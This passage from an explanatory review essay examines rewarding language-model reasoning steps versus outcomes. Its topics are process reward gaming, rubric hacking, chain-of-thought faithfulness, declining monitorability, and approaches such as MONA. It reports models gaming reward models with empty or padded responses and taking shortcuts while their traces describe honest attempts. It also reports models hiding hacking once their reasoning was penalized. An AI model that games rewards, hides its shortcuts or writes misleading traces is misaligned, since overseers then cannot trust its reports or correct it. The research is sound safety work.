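The researchers also searched for strings of 100 words or word fragments that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. One string raised the smaller Skywork PRM's average score on eight unseen solutions from 0.31 to 0.92. The larger Skywork PRM's score rose by only 0.06, and the Qwen PRM's score fell.

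Finally, they trained a general model with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from AIME 2024, using a PRM's score as the only reward. With the smaller Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy peaked at 3–4%. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 rounds and accuracy dropped to zero. The search for a string that would fool the Qwen PRM had failed, but training still produced wrong answers that it scored highly.

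Training on the Skywork PRM's scores produced elaborate solutions with flawed reasoning, while training on the Qwen PRM's scores produced the same sentence for every problem: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mistake, so even the response's worst step scores well.

Under any score based mainly on finding errors, a response with no mathematics is safer than a real attempt. If each step has a 95% chance of passing, independently of the others, all the steps of a ten-step solution pass only about 60% of the time. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) reports a milder case, in which training on step scores led to cautious analysis and short responses. The model often read the given conditions carefully but drew the wrong conclusion from them.

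To estimate how much of Skywork's higher reward came from style, the researchers had another model reword the trained model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average reward by 0.395, from 0.246 to 0.641. Rewording lowered it by 0.169, to 0.472. The researchers attribute that drop, 43% of the gain, to style.

Rewording ordinary solutions had lowered scores by only about 0.02, so the larger drop probably reflects phrasing the model learned because it raised the score. But the 0.02 figure was measured with the larger Skywork PRM, not the PRM used in training. The other 57% of the gain survived rewording, but it is not evidence of better reasoning either. Accuracy was near zero, so this part of the gain may come largely from more elaborate wrong arguments.

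The conditions were close to the worst possible for a process reward. The small model could solve hardly any of these competition problems, so training had few correct solutions to reinforce, and no outcome reward penalized wrong answers. Even a perfect PRM might have raised accuracy very little, although it would not have given these responses high scores. Under better conditions, *ScalePRM* improved mathematical accuracy by training on step scores alone. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* concludes that PRMs are often better than outcome reward models at selecting among solutions, but their advantage in training is less clear.

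### Rubrics that reward coverage

Two studies from 2026 suggest that a rubric, which splits quality into criteria a judge can check one at a time, is no harder to game than a general impression. The rubrics in these studies graded finished responses instead of reasoning traces, but a model can exploit either kind of rubric in the same way.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model with seven billion parameters on medical and science questions. GPT-4o-mini judged the responses in some runs, and a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged them in others. Three leading models then checked the judges' work. The researchers measured what share of the credit was rejected by all three checkers, counting only criteria that the judge had recently begun to mark as met. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% over training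 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. They counted a criterion as met when the response met only part of it, gave credit for things the response only implied, or accepted a response on the right topic when the criterion required a specific claim.

Better judging solved only part of the problem. After medical training with the strong judge, the three checkers preferred the trained model's responses on 86% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78% when they judged without it. They rated the trained model's responses more complete but less relevant, much less concise, and 0.85 points lower on a seven-point scale for factual correctness.

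Mahmoud and colleagues suggest the rubrics themselves were lopsided. About 90% of their weight went to things a response should contain, and only about 9% to avoiding errors or unwanted material. A rubric's author can list facts that a good answer should mention, but not every way an answer might be wrong.

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics, and its rubric score rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate criteria, written by doctors to assess whether a response handles the key decision well, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The paper attributes much of this decline to adding up the rubric criteria. When they are added up, a reminder to drink water can earn as many points as a correct decision about emergency care, and it is far easier to write. When told that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote more than 10,000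 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in a long text.

Accuracy on exam questions changed much less. Medical training lowered the model's score on a medical exam from 65.2% to 62.6%. Training the same starting model on science rubrics raised its score on graduate-level science questions from 41.1% to 44.7%. The medical training seems to have harmed the model's judgment about what to tell a patient more than its ability to pick the right answer.

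### A crude reward that did not cause padding

Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) found in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* that even a crude process reward can help. They had a language model write 50 reward functions and used each to train a three-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The best one gave 3 points for three or more lines of reasoning, 2 for two and 1 for one. With this reward the model solved 64.9% of the test problems, compared with 43.8% without it.

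The researchers found no sign that the trained model simply padded its answers with filler, the most obvious way to game this reward. It wrote about six lines per problem when it needed only three, but right answers had more lines than wrong ones (6.5 against 5.5), and more of their lines contained arithmetic.

The design gave the model little reason to pad its reasoning, because lines beyond the third earned nothing. Once every response to a question had at least three lines, they all received the same reasoning reward, so it no longer affected training. The model also received separate rewards for right answers and proper formatting throughout training, which lasted only 500 rounds. The reasoning reward may mostly have taught the model to write out its working at all.

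The benefit is probably somewhat exaggerated, because Ahmadi and colleagues chose the best of 50 rewards using the same test problems on which they reported its result. Still, luck alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 21 points on 1,319 problems. Such rewards can also be fragile. When they combined five rewards chosen at random from the 50, including one with harsh penalties, accuracy fell to 2.4% even though the model still earned rewards for right answers.

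### Countermeasures

The most direct defense is to give the process reward only when the answer is right. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongTraceRL*, used it for questions that require a model to connect eight facts scattered through long documents. Their process score $p$ was the share of the relevant people, places and things that the response named, scaled so that the best response to each question scored 1. The full reward was

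$$R = \begin{cases} 0.7 + 0.3\,p & \text{if the answer is right} \\ 0 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

If reasoning earned a reward even when the answer was wrong, a model could collect it by listing every name in the documents. A model with four billion parameters averaged 59.0 on five tests when its reasoning was rewarded only if its answer was correct, compared with 53.7 when it was trained on answers alone. Removing that condition lowered the average to 57.1, although the combined reward for reasoning and answers ended higher. Two larger models gained only 0.9 and 1.4 points over training on answers alone. *ReCode* (2025) applies the same condition to programming, rewarding reasoning only if the code works.

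Even with the condition, style can affect which right answers the model learns from. If the hasty judge from the flour example supplies $p$, the fluent response earns nothing because its answer is wrong. But the lucky response earns 0.94 and the sound one 0.91, so training still favors the lucky response, despite its faulty arithmetic. The condition also requires known answers, which developers lack in the cases where they most want a process reward.

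Another defense is to score a solution by its weakest step, because a chain of reasoning is correct only if every step is (*The Weakest Link Tells It All*, 2026). *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) compared this with the usual method of adding up step scores. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests for a seven-billion-parameter model.

| Training reward | Average accuracy |
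|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 39.5% |
| Sum of step scores, after 80 rounds | about 30% |
| Right answers only | 48.3% |
| Weakest step | 49.3% |
| Weakest step, plus right answers on a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

When the reward was the sum of the step scores, the model learned to write general thoughts about the problem, which scored well, and to avoid solving it. Training collapsed after 25 rounds. Scoring by the weakest step removes the incentive to add unnecessary steps, because an extra step can never raise the lowest score. This method also took about 30% as many rounds to reach the same accuracy as training that rewarded only the final answer.

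But a model can raise its lowest step score by leaving out a step, so the method does not stop it from writing too little. After about 270 rounds, Cheng and colleagues' model began writing "Thank you" or nothing, and the PRM gave these responses high scores. The 49.3% comes from a version saved before accuracy collapsed. The Qwen PRM in *Reward Under Attack* also scored solutions by their weakest step, and it led to the same kind of empty response.

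Adding correct answers for a tenth of the problems kept training stable, which makes it a practical safeguard when a developer can check only some answers. Its benefit for accuracy is less certain. Most of the five-point lead over answer-only training came from one test, AMC 2023, and the average lead on the other four was only about 0.6 points.

A similar idea helps with rubrics. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* grouped related criteria and gave credit for a group only if the response met all of them. With the wording unchanged, this raised the score on the doctors' criteria from 26.0 to 34.9. Rewriting each group as a single standard, with a condition that voids it, raised it further, to 36.8. Making the responses 42% shorter had almost no effect, so length alone was not the cause. All these scores are still well below the untrained model's 54.1, because a model can make up for failing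 one group by satisfying others.

Developers can also change the scorer during training so that the model can't keep exploiting the same weakness. Shao and colleagues did this when they retrained their proof judge on proofs that had become harder to grade. *RubricArmor* describes a method that takes fewer resources, which is to drop some of a rubric's criteria at random in each round, though its own method is to repair faulty rubrics before training starts. Wang, Tian and colleagues warn that when the scorer is updated, it and the model can adapt to each other in ways that preserve their shared blind spots. Retraining helps only if something else, such as extra checking or human labels, reveals what the scorer got wrong.

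Some developers limit how long the process reward lasts. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a model learned to edit video with software tools. With a fixed process reward, it kept gathering evidence but often stopped before committing to a result, and after 30 rounds its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. Fading out the process reward between rounds 20 and 30 reduced the problem. On a type of task called Fine Cut, the model gained 0.141 over its untrained score, compared with 0.050 when trained on outcomes alone. On three other types of task, the two methods did about equally well.

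Knowing when to stop training is harder without an outcome reward. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a test that needs no outside judge. They show the model the rubric, let it write responses, and measure how likely it would have been to write them without seeing the rubric. This likelihood rises as the model learns the rubric's criteria. In all four of their main runs, it peaked within 100 rounds of the peak in the three checkers' scores. The weak judge's score kept rising until training was almost over.

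A developer can also check the claims in a trace against facts. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) describes a reward that gives each sentence of reasoning +1 if supplied evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 otherwise, alongside a reward for the right answer. This penalizes confident falsehoods, though a similar reward that Kim and colleagues used in chess hardly improved the choice of moves. A sentence that repeats a fact from the evidence also gets the same reward as one that advances the argument, so a model could still increase its reward by filling its reasoning with true but useless statements.

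## Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

Rewarding a reasoning trace can make an answer more accurate only if the trace helps produce the answer, or if the reward also changes something else that does. A model's answer does not always follow from its trace. In the grade-school mathematics experiment by Kim and colleagues, the model trained on final answers alone got 76% of them right, but only 62% of its answers matched the conclusion of its own trace. So on at least 14% of the problems, it gave the right answer even though its trace had not reached that answer.

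A trace is faithful to the degree that it reflects the computation that produced the answer. A trace can be faithful, correct or readable without being either of the others. In the flour problem, where the right answer is 450 grams, that could happen as follows.

- Faithful only: the model works in a jumble of languages and abbreviations that nobody can follow. It takes 300 ÷ 4 to be 70, multiplies by 6 and answers 420, using exactly the figures it wrote down.
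- Correct only: the model remembers from its training that the answer is 450. The trace contains an accurate calculation in the same unreadable jumble, but the calculation plays no part in the answer.
- Readable only: the question mentions that somebody's grandmother uses 440 grams. The model adopts her figure, then writes clear sentences that reach it through a false multiplication.

A judge can tell from reading a trace whether it is correct and readable, but not whether it is faithful. Researchers test faithfulness by checking whether the answer depends on the written steps and whether the steps mention what influenced the answer. A reward for good reasoning can make answers more accurate by improving the written steps only if the answers depend on those steps. Someone who reads traces to catch misbehavior also needs them to mention the influences that matter.

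### What people can report about their own thinking

Psychologists had the same problem with people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often can't observe what caused their behavior, so they name a cause that seems plausible. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

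Nisbett and Wilson also drew on a much older experiment by Norman Maier. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other. One solution was to attach a weight to a cord and swing it. When people got stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord moving, and they typically found this solution within a minute. Fewer than a third credited the hint. One person who didn't, a psychology professor, described picturing monkeys swinging from trees.

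Ericsson and Simon replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that these studies had asked for the wrong kind of report. People can say what they are attending to while they work, because it is already in their short-term memory. If someone later asks why they did something, they may have to infer the reason, and the inference can be wrong. Ericsson and Simon therefore trusted what people said while doing a task much more than explanations they gave afterwards. Even thinking aloud leaves things out, though. For example, a chess master who recognizes a position can name a good move without being able to say how they recognized it.

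A model writes its reasoning trace before its answer, and writing it can make the difference between failing and succeeding. This makes the trace more like the paper on which someone does long division than like thinking aloud, which barely affects how well people do. Fox, Ericsson and Best combined 94 studies in 2011 and found that thinking aloud had an average effect on performance indistinguishable from zero, although asking people to explain their thoughts did change their performance. People who think aloud are mostly reporting thoughts they would have had anyway.

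### When the text does the work

A standard language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers to choose each word, so it can't solve a problem in a single pass if the problem needs more successive steps than the layers can carry out. But once the model has written an intermediate result, such as "75 g per person", that text becomes part of the input for the next word, and later steps can start from 75 instead of working it out again.

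Writing out its reasoning can make a model much more accurate. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues gave Google's largest model at the time a few examples with worked steps, and its accuracy on GSM8K, the grade-school problem set, rose from 18% to 57%. ("Chain of thought" is another name for the reasoning trace.) The researchers also tested whether the extra words merely gave the model more time to compute. Writing a row of dots before the answer brought no benefit, and neither did writing the reasoning after the answer, so the gain came from meaningful steps written beforehand.

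A more direct test is to alter a trace partway through and see whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of faithfulness in reasoning models, describes three ways to do this: cutting the trace short, rewording it and inserting a mistake. If a model still answers 450 after someone changes "75 g" to "95 g" in its working, the answer did not depend on that line. Lanham and colleagues ran tests of this kind on models from the AI company Anthropic in 2023, and the results varied greatly with the type of question. Answers to algebra word problems often changed when the researchers cut the reasoning short, while answers to easy science questions hardly ever did.

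The written reasoning therefore seems to matter most on problems that a model can't solve without it. Rewarding better steps is more likely to improve answers to those problems than to improve answers the model could have given immediately.

### Traces that help without making sense

Even when a trace helps, the help may not come from what it appears to mean. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested this with mazes, where a program can check every line of a trace. Each maze was a grid of 30 by 30 cells, and the model had to give a route from a start cell to a goal cell. The researchers trained small models, with half a billion parameters, from scratch. The training traces came from A*, a standard search method that explores the most promising cell first. It ranks each cell $n$ by

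$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of moves it took to get there and $h(n)$ is the distance to the goal if no walls were in the way. A cell that is seven moves from the start, six columns from the goal and two rows from it has $g = 7$ and $h = 8$, so $f = 15$. The trace records the cell's position with its values of $g$ and $h$ each time the method adds or finishes with a cell. A program can therefore tell whether a model's trace is a valid run of the search.

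Models trained on traces and routes did much better than models trained on routes alone, but the first group often found a correct route after an invalid trace. Valmeekam and colleagues then trained other models on traces swapped between mazes, so each trace described a search of a different maze from the one in the question. These models did about as well as the ones trained on correct traces, and better on kinds of maze absent from the training data. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct routes raised accuracy further without consistently making the traces more valid, and in some cases validity fell. Kim and colleagues saw a similar pattern in chess when they rewarded only moves.

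A swapped trace contains no information about the maze in question, so practice in following a correct search did not help these models. The extra computation that comes with writing more words may have helped them. The dots brought no benefit, which seems to conflict with this explanation, but Wei and colleagues only prompted an existing model to write them. Pfau and colleagues found in 2024 that models can learn to use meaningless filler to solve certain artificial problems, though only after training designed for the purpose.

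The maze models differ greatly from commercial models. They were trained only on mazes and search records, and their traces consisted of coordinates and costs. A general language model has learned from an enormous amount of text how a figure in one sentence bears on the next, so it may be more likely to use the content of its trace. The maze results show that a trace can raise accuracy without being sound, but not how often this happens in large models. Valmeekam and colleagues point out that there is no agreed way to check the long, rambling traces of such models line by line.

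### Influences that go unmentioned

Some tests of faithfulness closely resemble Maier's experiment with the cords. A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that favors a different option. If the model switches to the hinted option, the hint presumably influenced it, and the researcher checks whether the trace mentions the hint. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the hint was a sentence at the start of the question saying that a Stanford professor thinks a certain answer is right. That answer was chosen at random from the options the model had not picked.

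Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran a larger test of this kind in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), with six types of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Traces that left the hint out were longer on average than the others. The human raters in the forecasting tournament gave longer explanations higher marks, so similar raters might have preferred the less faithful traces. Rewarding these models for right answers made them mention hints more often at first, but this soon leveled off.

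Later findings are more mixed. *Lie to Me* cites a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than similar models without reasoning training, although the comparison used only one kind of hint and one set of questions. The paper also cites evidence that some models' private reasoning may be more faithful than the explanations they show to users.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects to this test because a trace can leave out a hint and still be faithful. No short text can list everything that affected a large computation. Suppose the hint favors option C, and the model then writes four sentences about the evidence for C and chooses C because of them. The trace doesn't mention the professor, but it still led to the answer. A model can also mention a hint that didn't influence it, so a mention doesn't prove much either. The study tested only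 small models, with three to eight billion parameters.

This objection matters for whether rewarding reasoning would improve answers. If the hint changed the steps and the steps changed the answer, rewarding the model for weighing the evidence on both sides could improve the answer, even though the trace never mentioned the professor. If the model had settled on C before it wrote anything, the same reward would improve only the written reasoning. Counting how often traces mention the professor can't distinguish these cases, so researchers would have to edit the steps and see whether the answer changes.

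### Hard problems solved without writing

The most capable models depend on written steps less than earlier ones did. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before release, reported in December 2026 that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind the announcement, adds that some properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

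One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The best of the earlier models that AISI tested could only solve problems estimated to take people about six minutes.

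OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces this ability partly to a model's basic skill at predicting text. Developers measure that skill with perplexity. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the $i$-th word of a text before seeing it, the perplexity over $N$ words is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\right)$$

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A model that always gives the actual next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity before reinforcement learning reason better without written steps. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of this link. The link probably exists because people often leave out the working when they write. To predict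 the number that follows "the total therefore comes to", a model has to do the sum internally.

Some design changes have the same effect. draganover cites press reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs its input through the same layers several times before it produces each word. Each extra pass adds successive steps of calculation, which earlier models could add only by writing more text.

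None of this proves that such a model ignores its trace when it writes one. A person who can multiply two-digit numbers mentally may still use written figures when they are available. But fewer problems now require written steps, and those were the problems where rewarding better steps had the clearest way to improve the answer.

Models are also getting better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. When AISI asked models to leave out specified content, recent models managed this better than earlier ones, though they had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase this control. AISI did not measure how often models leave content out in ordinary use, without being told to. But the better a model can adjust its text separately from its other calculations, the less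 a reader can learn from a pleasing trace about how the model reached its answer.

### What a reward on the words changes

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts, a form of reward hacking, to the model's written reasoning as well. The figures for this run come from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and was not part of any model that Google released.

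During training, hacking-related terms became 61% rarer in the traces, so the model openly discussed its shortcuts much less. Signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose there were 1,000 shortcuts at the start, and that their number grew in line with the signs of hacking, to 1,260. By a rough estimate, the shortcuts the model didn't mention then rose from 112 to about 459, while those it discussed fell by only 10%, from 888 to about 801. Most of the 61% fall in hacking terms would therefore have come from traces that still discussed a shortcut but used fewer or milder words for it.

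In a comparable run that no longer scored the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change in wording, but weaker evidence that it caused the rise in hacking, because models often find more shortcuts as training goes on, even when no one penalizes their reasoning.

Such a penalty is likely to fail. Suppose a model can either pass a test honestly 30% of the time or exploit a flaw in the test and pass every time. It earns 1 point for passing and loses 0.5 points if it discusses the flaw in its reasoning trace.

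| What the model does | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Shortcut, discussed in the trace | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A larger penalty would make a shortcut the model discusses in its reasoning score worse than an honest attempt. But an unmentioned shortcut would still earn the full point, so only fixing the test can make the honest attempt the best choice. The penalty also removes the easiest evidence that the test needs fixing, which is one reason Google says it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

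A reward for expert-looking reasoning has the same weakness. If a judge gives a bonus whenever a trace includes a check, the empty check in the fluent flour response gets the same bonus as redoing the calculation. A real check gets a higher reward only if it finds a mistake and the reward also depends on the answer.

A trace can also become misleading when nobody judges its content. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments in which publicly available models learned to exploit flaws in their training tasks. Some runs penalized the model for drifting away from an earlier version of itself, as DeepSeek's training loop did. In those runs, the models still learned to exploit the flaws, but their traces described an honest attempt to solve the problem. The penalty is higher for words that the earlier version would rarely have written,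 and that version presumably seldom wrote about cheating, so an ordinary-sounding trace would have received a smaller penalty.

Rewarding steps can still help indirectly. The same parameters produce both the written reasoning and the answer, so a model that learns to write correct arithmetic may also get better at the arithmetic it does internally. The size of this effect is uncertain, because when Kim and colleagues rewarded steps on grade-school problems, the written arithmetic improved greatly but the share of right answers barely changed.

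Developers may also be able to strengthen the connection between the trace and the answer. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a reward for traces that are informative about what the model goes on to write. It is based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a single trace $c$ and answer $y$ to a question $x$, the information gained is

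$$\log_2 \frac{p(y \mid x, c)}{p(y \mid x)}$$

If a model would answer 450 with a probability of 0.25 without the trace and 1 with it, the trace supplies 2 bits of information. If the probability was already 0.9 without the trace, a trace that supports this answer can supply at most about 0.15 bits. This also shows why traces for easy questions reveal so little.

The method needs no answer key and no judge of the reasoning, so it doesn't reward the model for reasoning that merely looks good to a judge. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose reasoning traces earlier training had made less revealing, for example by compressing them or by penalizing what a monitor could see. All three became easier to monitor. In models without that earlier training, the method made the trace more relevant to the final answer. A reward for better reasoning steps would need that relevance to improve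 answers through the written text.

Greater relevance doesn't make the answers right, though. A trace containing the error 300 ÷ 4 = 70 is perfectly informative about the wrong answer, 420, that is calculated from it. A trace that just states the answer in its first line is equally informative but contains no reasoning.

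## When to supervise the process, the outcome or both

Developers may have reasons to reward good reasoning even where it doesn't make answers more accurate. Results can come too late to train on, and a model trained on results may learn to get them in ways nobody wants. Stuhlmüller and Byun make this argument in detail in *The spectrum* (2022), an essay from Ought, which was then studying how AI could help review scientific literature. Holden Karnofsky later took up the idea, and *Thoughts on Process-Based Supervision* notes that he got it mainly from Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people intend.

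### The case for supervising the process

The argument depends on four premises.

1. Some important tasks have outcomes that arrive too late to learn from, or that nobody can observe.
2. When developers do measure outcomes, a capable system will eventually find unwanted ways to raise the measure.
3. People can split these tasks into short steps and judge each step on its merits.
4. Sound steps lead to good results.

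The first premise is plainly true of some tasks, such as Ought's examples of predicting a vaccine's effects over decades and deciding how to govern AI. Learning from outcomes can also be harmful, because a system that learned pandemic policy by trial and error would have to let some policies fail. Developers can train on short-range questions instead and hope that the skill transfers to long-range ones, but a model's accuracy in predicting next month is weak evidence of its accuracy in predicting 2050.

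The second premise is about measures that don't fully separate what is good from what seems good. Ought expects capable systems to eventually tamper with a sensor or corrupt an institution if that is the easiest way to get a high score. One objection is that models game reasoning scores too, but supporters of process supervision can answer that one bad step that fools a reader is usually less dangerous and easier to catch than a long plan to corrupt the measurement.

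Ought supports the third premise with the example of the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed. Archaeologists likewise trust their dates for the first stone tools because they can explain how they dated the surrounding sediment. But much of the knowledge behind these steps had already been tested against outcomes. Political forecasting has few components that reliable, and a forecast can pass every check and still rest on the wrong comparison, so the fourth premise is weak there as well.

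Ought concedes that training a whole system on its results could almost always do better on any single measure. In image recognition and language processing, systems trained that way replaced systems that people had designed in separate, understandable parts. The case for supervising the process is therefore strongest where outcomes are unavailable or dangerous to optimize. Process supervision could improve accuracy or safety without improving the other, though OpenAI hoped it would improve both.

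### Training on approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the worry about gaming into a training method. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces an action partly for the rewards that come after it. MONA trains each action only on its own reward,

$$r(s,a) = r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward for action $a$ in situation $s$, and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer beforehand.

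In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned one reward for correct tests, even if they didn't cover the whole problem, and another for code that passed them. The model could therefore earn both rewards by writing easy tests and a program that solved only part of the problem.

| | Reward for tests | Reward for code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
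| Trivial tests | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

Ordinary training favors the trivial tests because they lead to a higher total reward. Under MONA, both choices score 0.9 at the first step, so the model has no reason to make the tests easy. In the experiment, ordinary training produced tests that were too simple. The model's measured reward was high, but its code did badly on tests it hadn't written. The MONA-trained model earned less measured reward but wrote better code.

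So a process reward can work better than an outcome reward when the model can influence how its outcome is measured. The model can't do this in the flour problem, because nothing it writes can change the correct answer from 450 grams.

MONA's protection also depends on the overseer not using the action's results. When Farquhar and colleagues set the approval by having a fixed model finish the task and scoring the result, the gaming came back. Many process rewards in mathematics score steps this way, so they don't provide MONA's protection.

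Even when MONA works, it can keep a system from taking good actions that its overseer doesn't recognize as good. When the Go program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol, its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer judging moves in advance would probably have rejected it. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would have difficulty producing such a move. They didn't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, in which developers could probably still detect and fix reward gaming.

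MONA also does not prevent gaming that takes only one step, such as flattering a user or hard-coding the expected test results. Reasoning that merely looks expert is another example, because the model still gains by convincing the overseer that the current step is good, even though it no longer gains by setting up a later deception.

### The case for outcomes

A judge of reasoning usually has the same information as the model. According to *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), a model judge can therefore pass on its own biases and limitations, whereas an outcome adds evidence that didn't exist when the forecast was made. For example, even a well-argued forecast that a ceasefire will hold loses points if the ceasefire collapses.

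Rewarding outcomes can also reinforce methods that experts would have rejected, such as AlphaGo's move 37. That is safe in Go because the rules define winning exactly. When the measure of success is less exact, an unfamiliar method that scores well could be a real improvement or a way of gaming the measure, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

Outcomes are often less clear outside games. Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, describes a British review from 1951 of 36 assessments of Communist intentions. The reviewers judged 25 correct, three incorrect and eight "not yet proved incorrect". They admitted that some of the assessments were worded vaguely enough to leave a wide margin of error. The count also left out the Berlin Blockade and the North Korean invasion of South Korea, which the analysts had missed entirely. An accurate warning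 can also look wrong afterwards because the government acted on it and prevented the event.

People also learn the wrong lessons from single outcomes. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, describe a cycle in which critics blame an agency for missing an attack, so it issues more warnings. The critics then blame it for false alarms, so it issues fewer. The agency swaps one kind of error for the other without getting better at telling real threats from false ones.

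These problems are a reason to measure outcomes better rather than ignore them. Forecasters can give probabilities on precisely worded questions with deadlines and be scored over many of them. Riehle cites a study of Canadian intelligence forecasts in which 80% were clear enough to score and the analysts were remarkably accurate. Tetlock and Mellers propose using such scores to learn which kinds of training, hiring and incentives work. Even an agency that mostly supervises process could use outcomes this way.

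### Noise shrinks with more data, but bias doesn't

Suppose a developer wants to know which of two forecasters is better. One is right 62% of the time and the other 58%, and they answer separate sets of yes-or-no questions. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are their true accuracies, the number of questions each must answer for a 95% chance that the better one comes out ahead is about

$$n = \frac{1.645^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{2.706 \times 0.4792}{0.0016} \approx 810$$

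The 1.645 comes from the bell curve, where 95% of values fall below the point 1.645 standard deviations above the average. If both forecasters answer the same questions and their results correlate at .5, about 405 questions are enough, though collecting even that many could take years.

A judge can score both forecasters' reasoning today. But suppose the judge likes longer explanations and the weaker forecaster writes them. On a ten-point scale, the weaker forecaster averages 6.5 and the stronger one 6.0, with a standard deviation of 2 for single explanations. The table shows the chance that each method picks the stronger forecaster.

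| Questions or explanations per forecaster | By outcomes | By the judge's scores |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 61% | 19% |
| 100 | 72% | 4% |
| 810 | 95% | practically 0% |

More questions make the outcome comparison more reliable, whereas more grading by a biased judge only makes the developer more certain of the wrong choice. An unbiased judge would be far better than outcomes here because it could give a good answer within days, but the developer can't tell from the scores alone whether the judge is biased.

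The same trade-off appears in training. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* that scoring each stage of a forecaster's work can reduce the noise in training without changing its average direction. The proof assumes that the score is calibrated, meaning that it equals, on average, the final reward the model can expect from that point. The judge's scores in the example are not calibrated.

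### Forecasting as a test case

Forecasting is hard to supervise by process or by outcome, because no program can check most of the reasoning and outcomes are noisy. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and 100,000 automatically generated ones. The model received earlier news headlines and gave a probability, and its reward was the negative of its Brier score.

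On 1,265 later questions, combining seven of the trained model's forecasts gave a Brier score of 0.190 on the 0-to-1 scale. The untrained model scored 0.215, OpenAI's much larger o1 scored 0.202, and the market scored 0.151.

Even a reward based on a scoring rule that favors honest forecasts can make a model overconfident. When Turtel and colleagues used DeepSeek's advantage formula, which divides by the standard deviation, 39% of the forecasts were within ten percentage points of 0 or 100%. Without that division, only 8% were.

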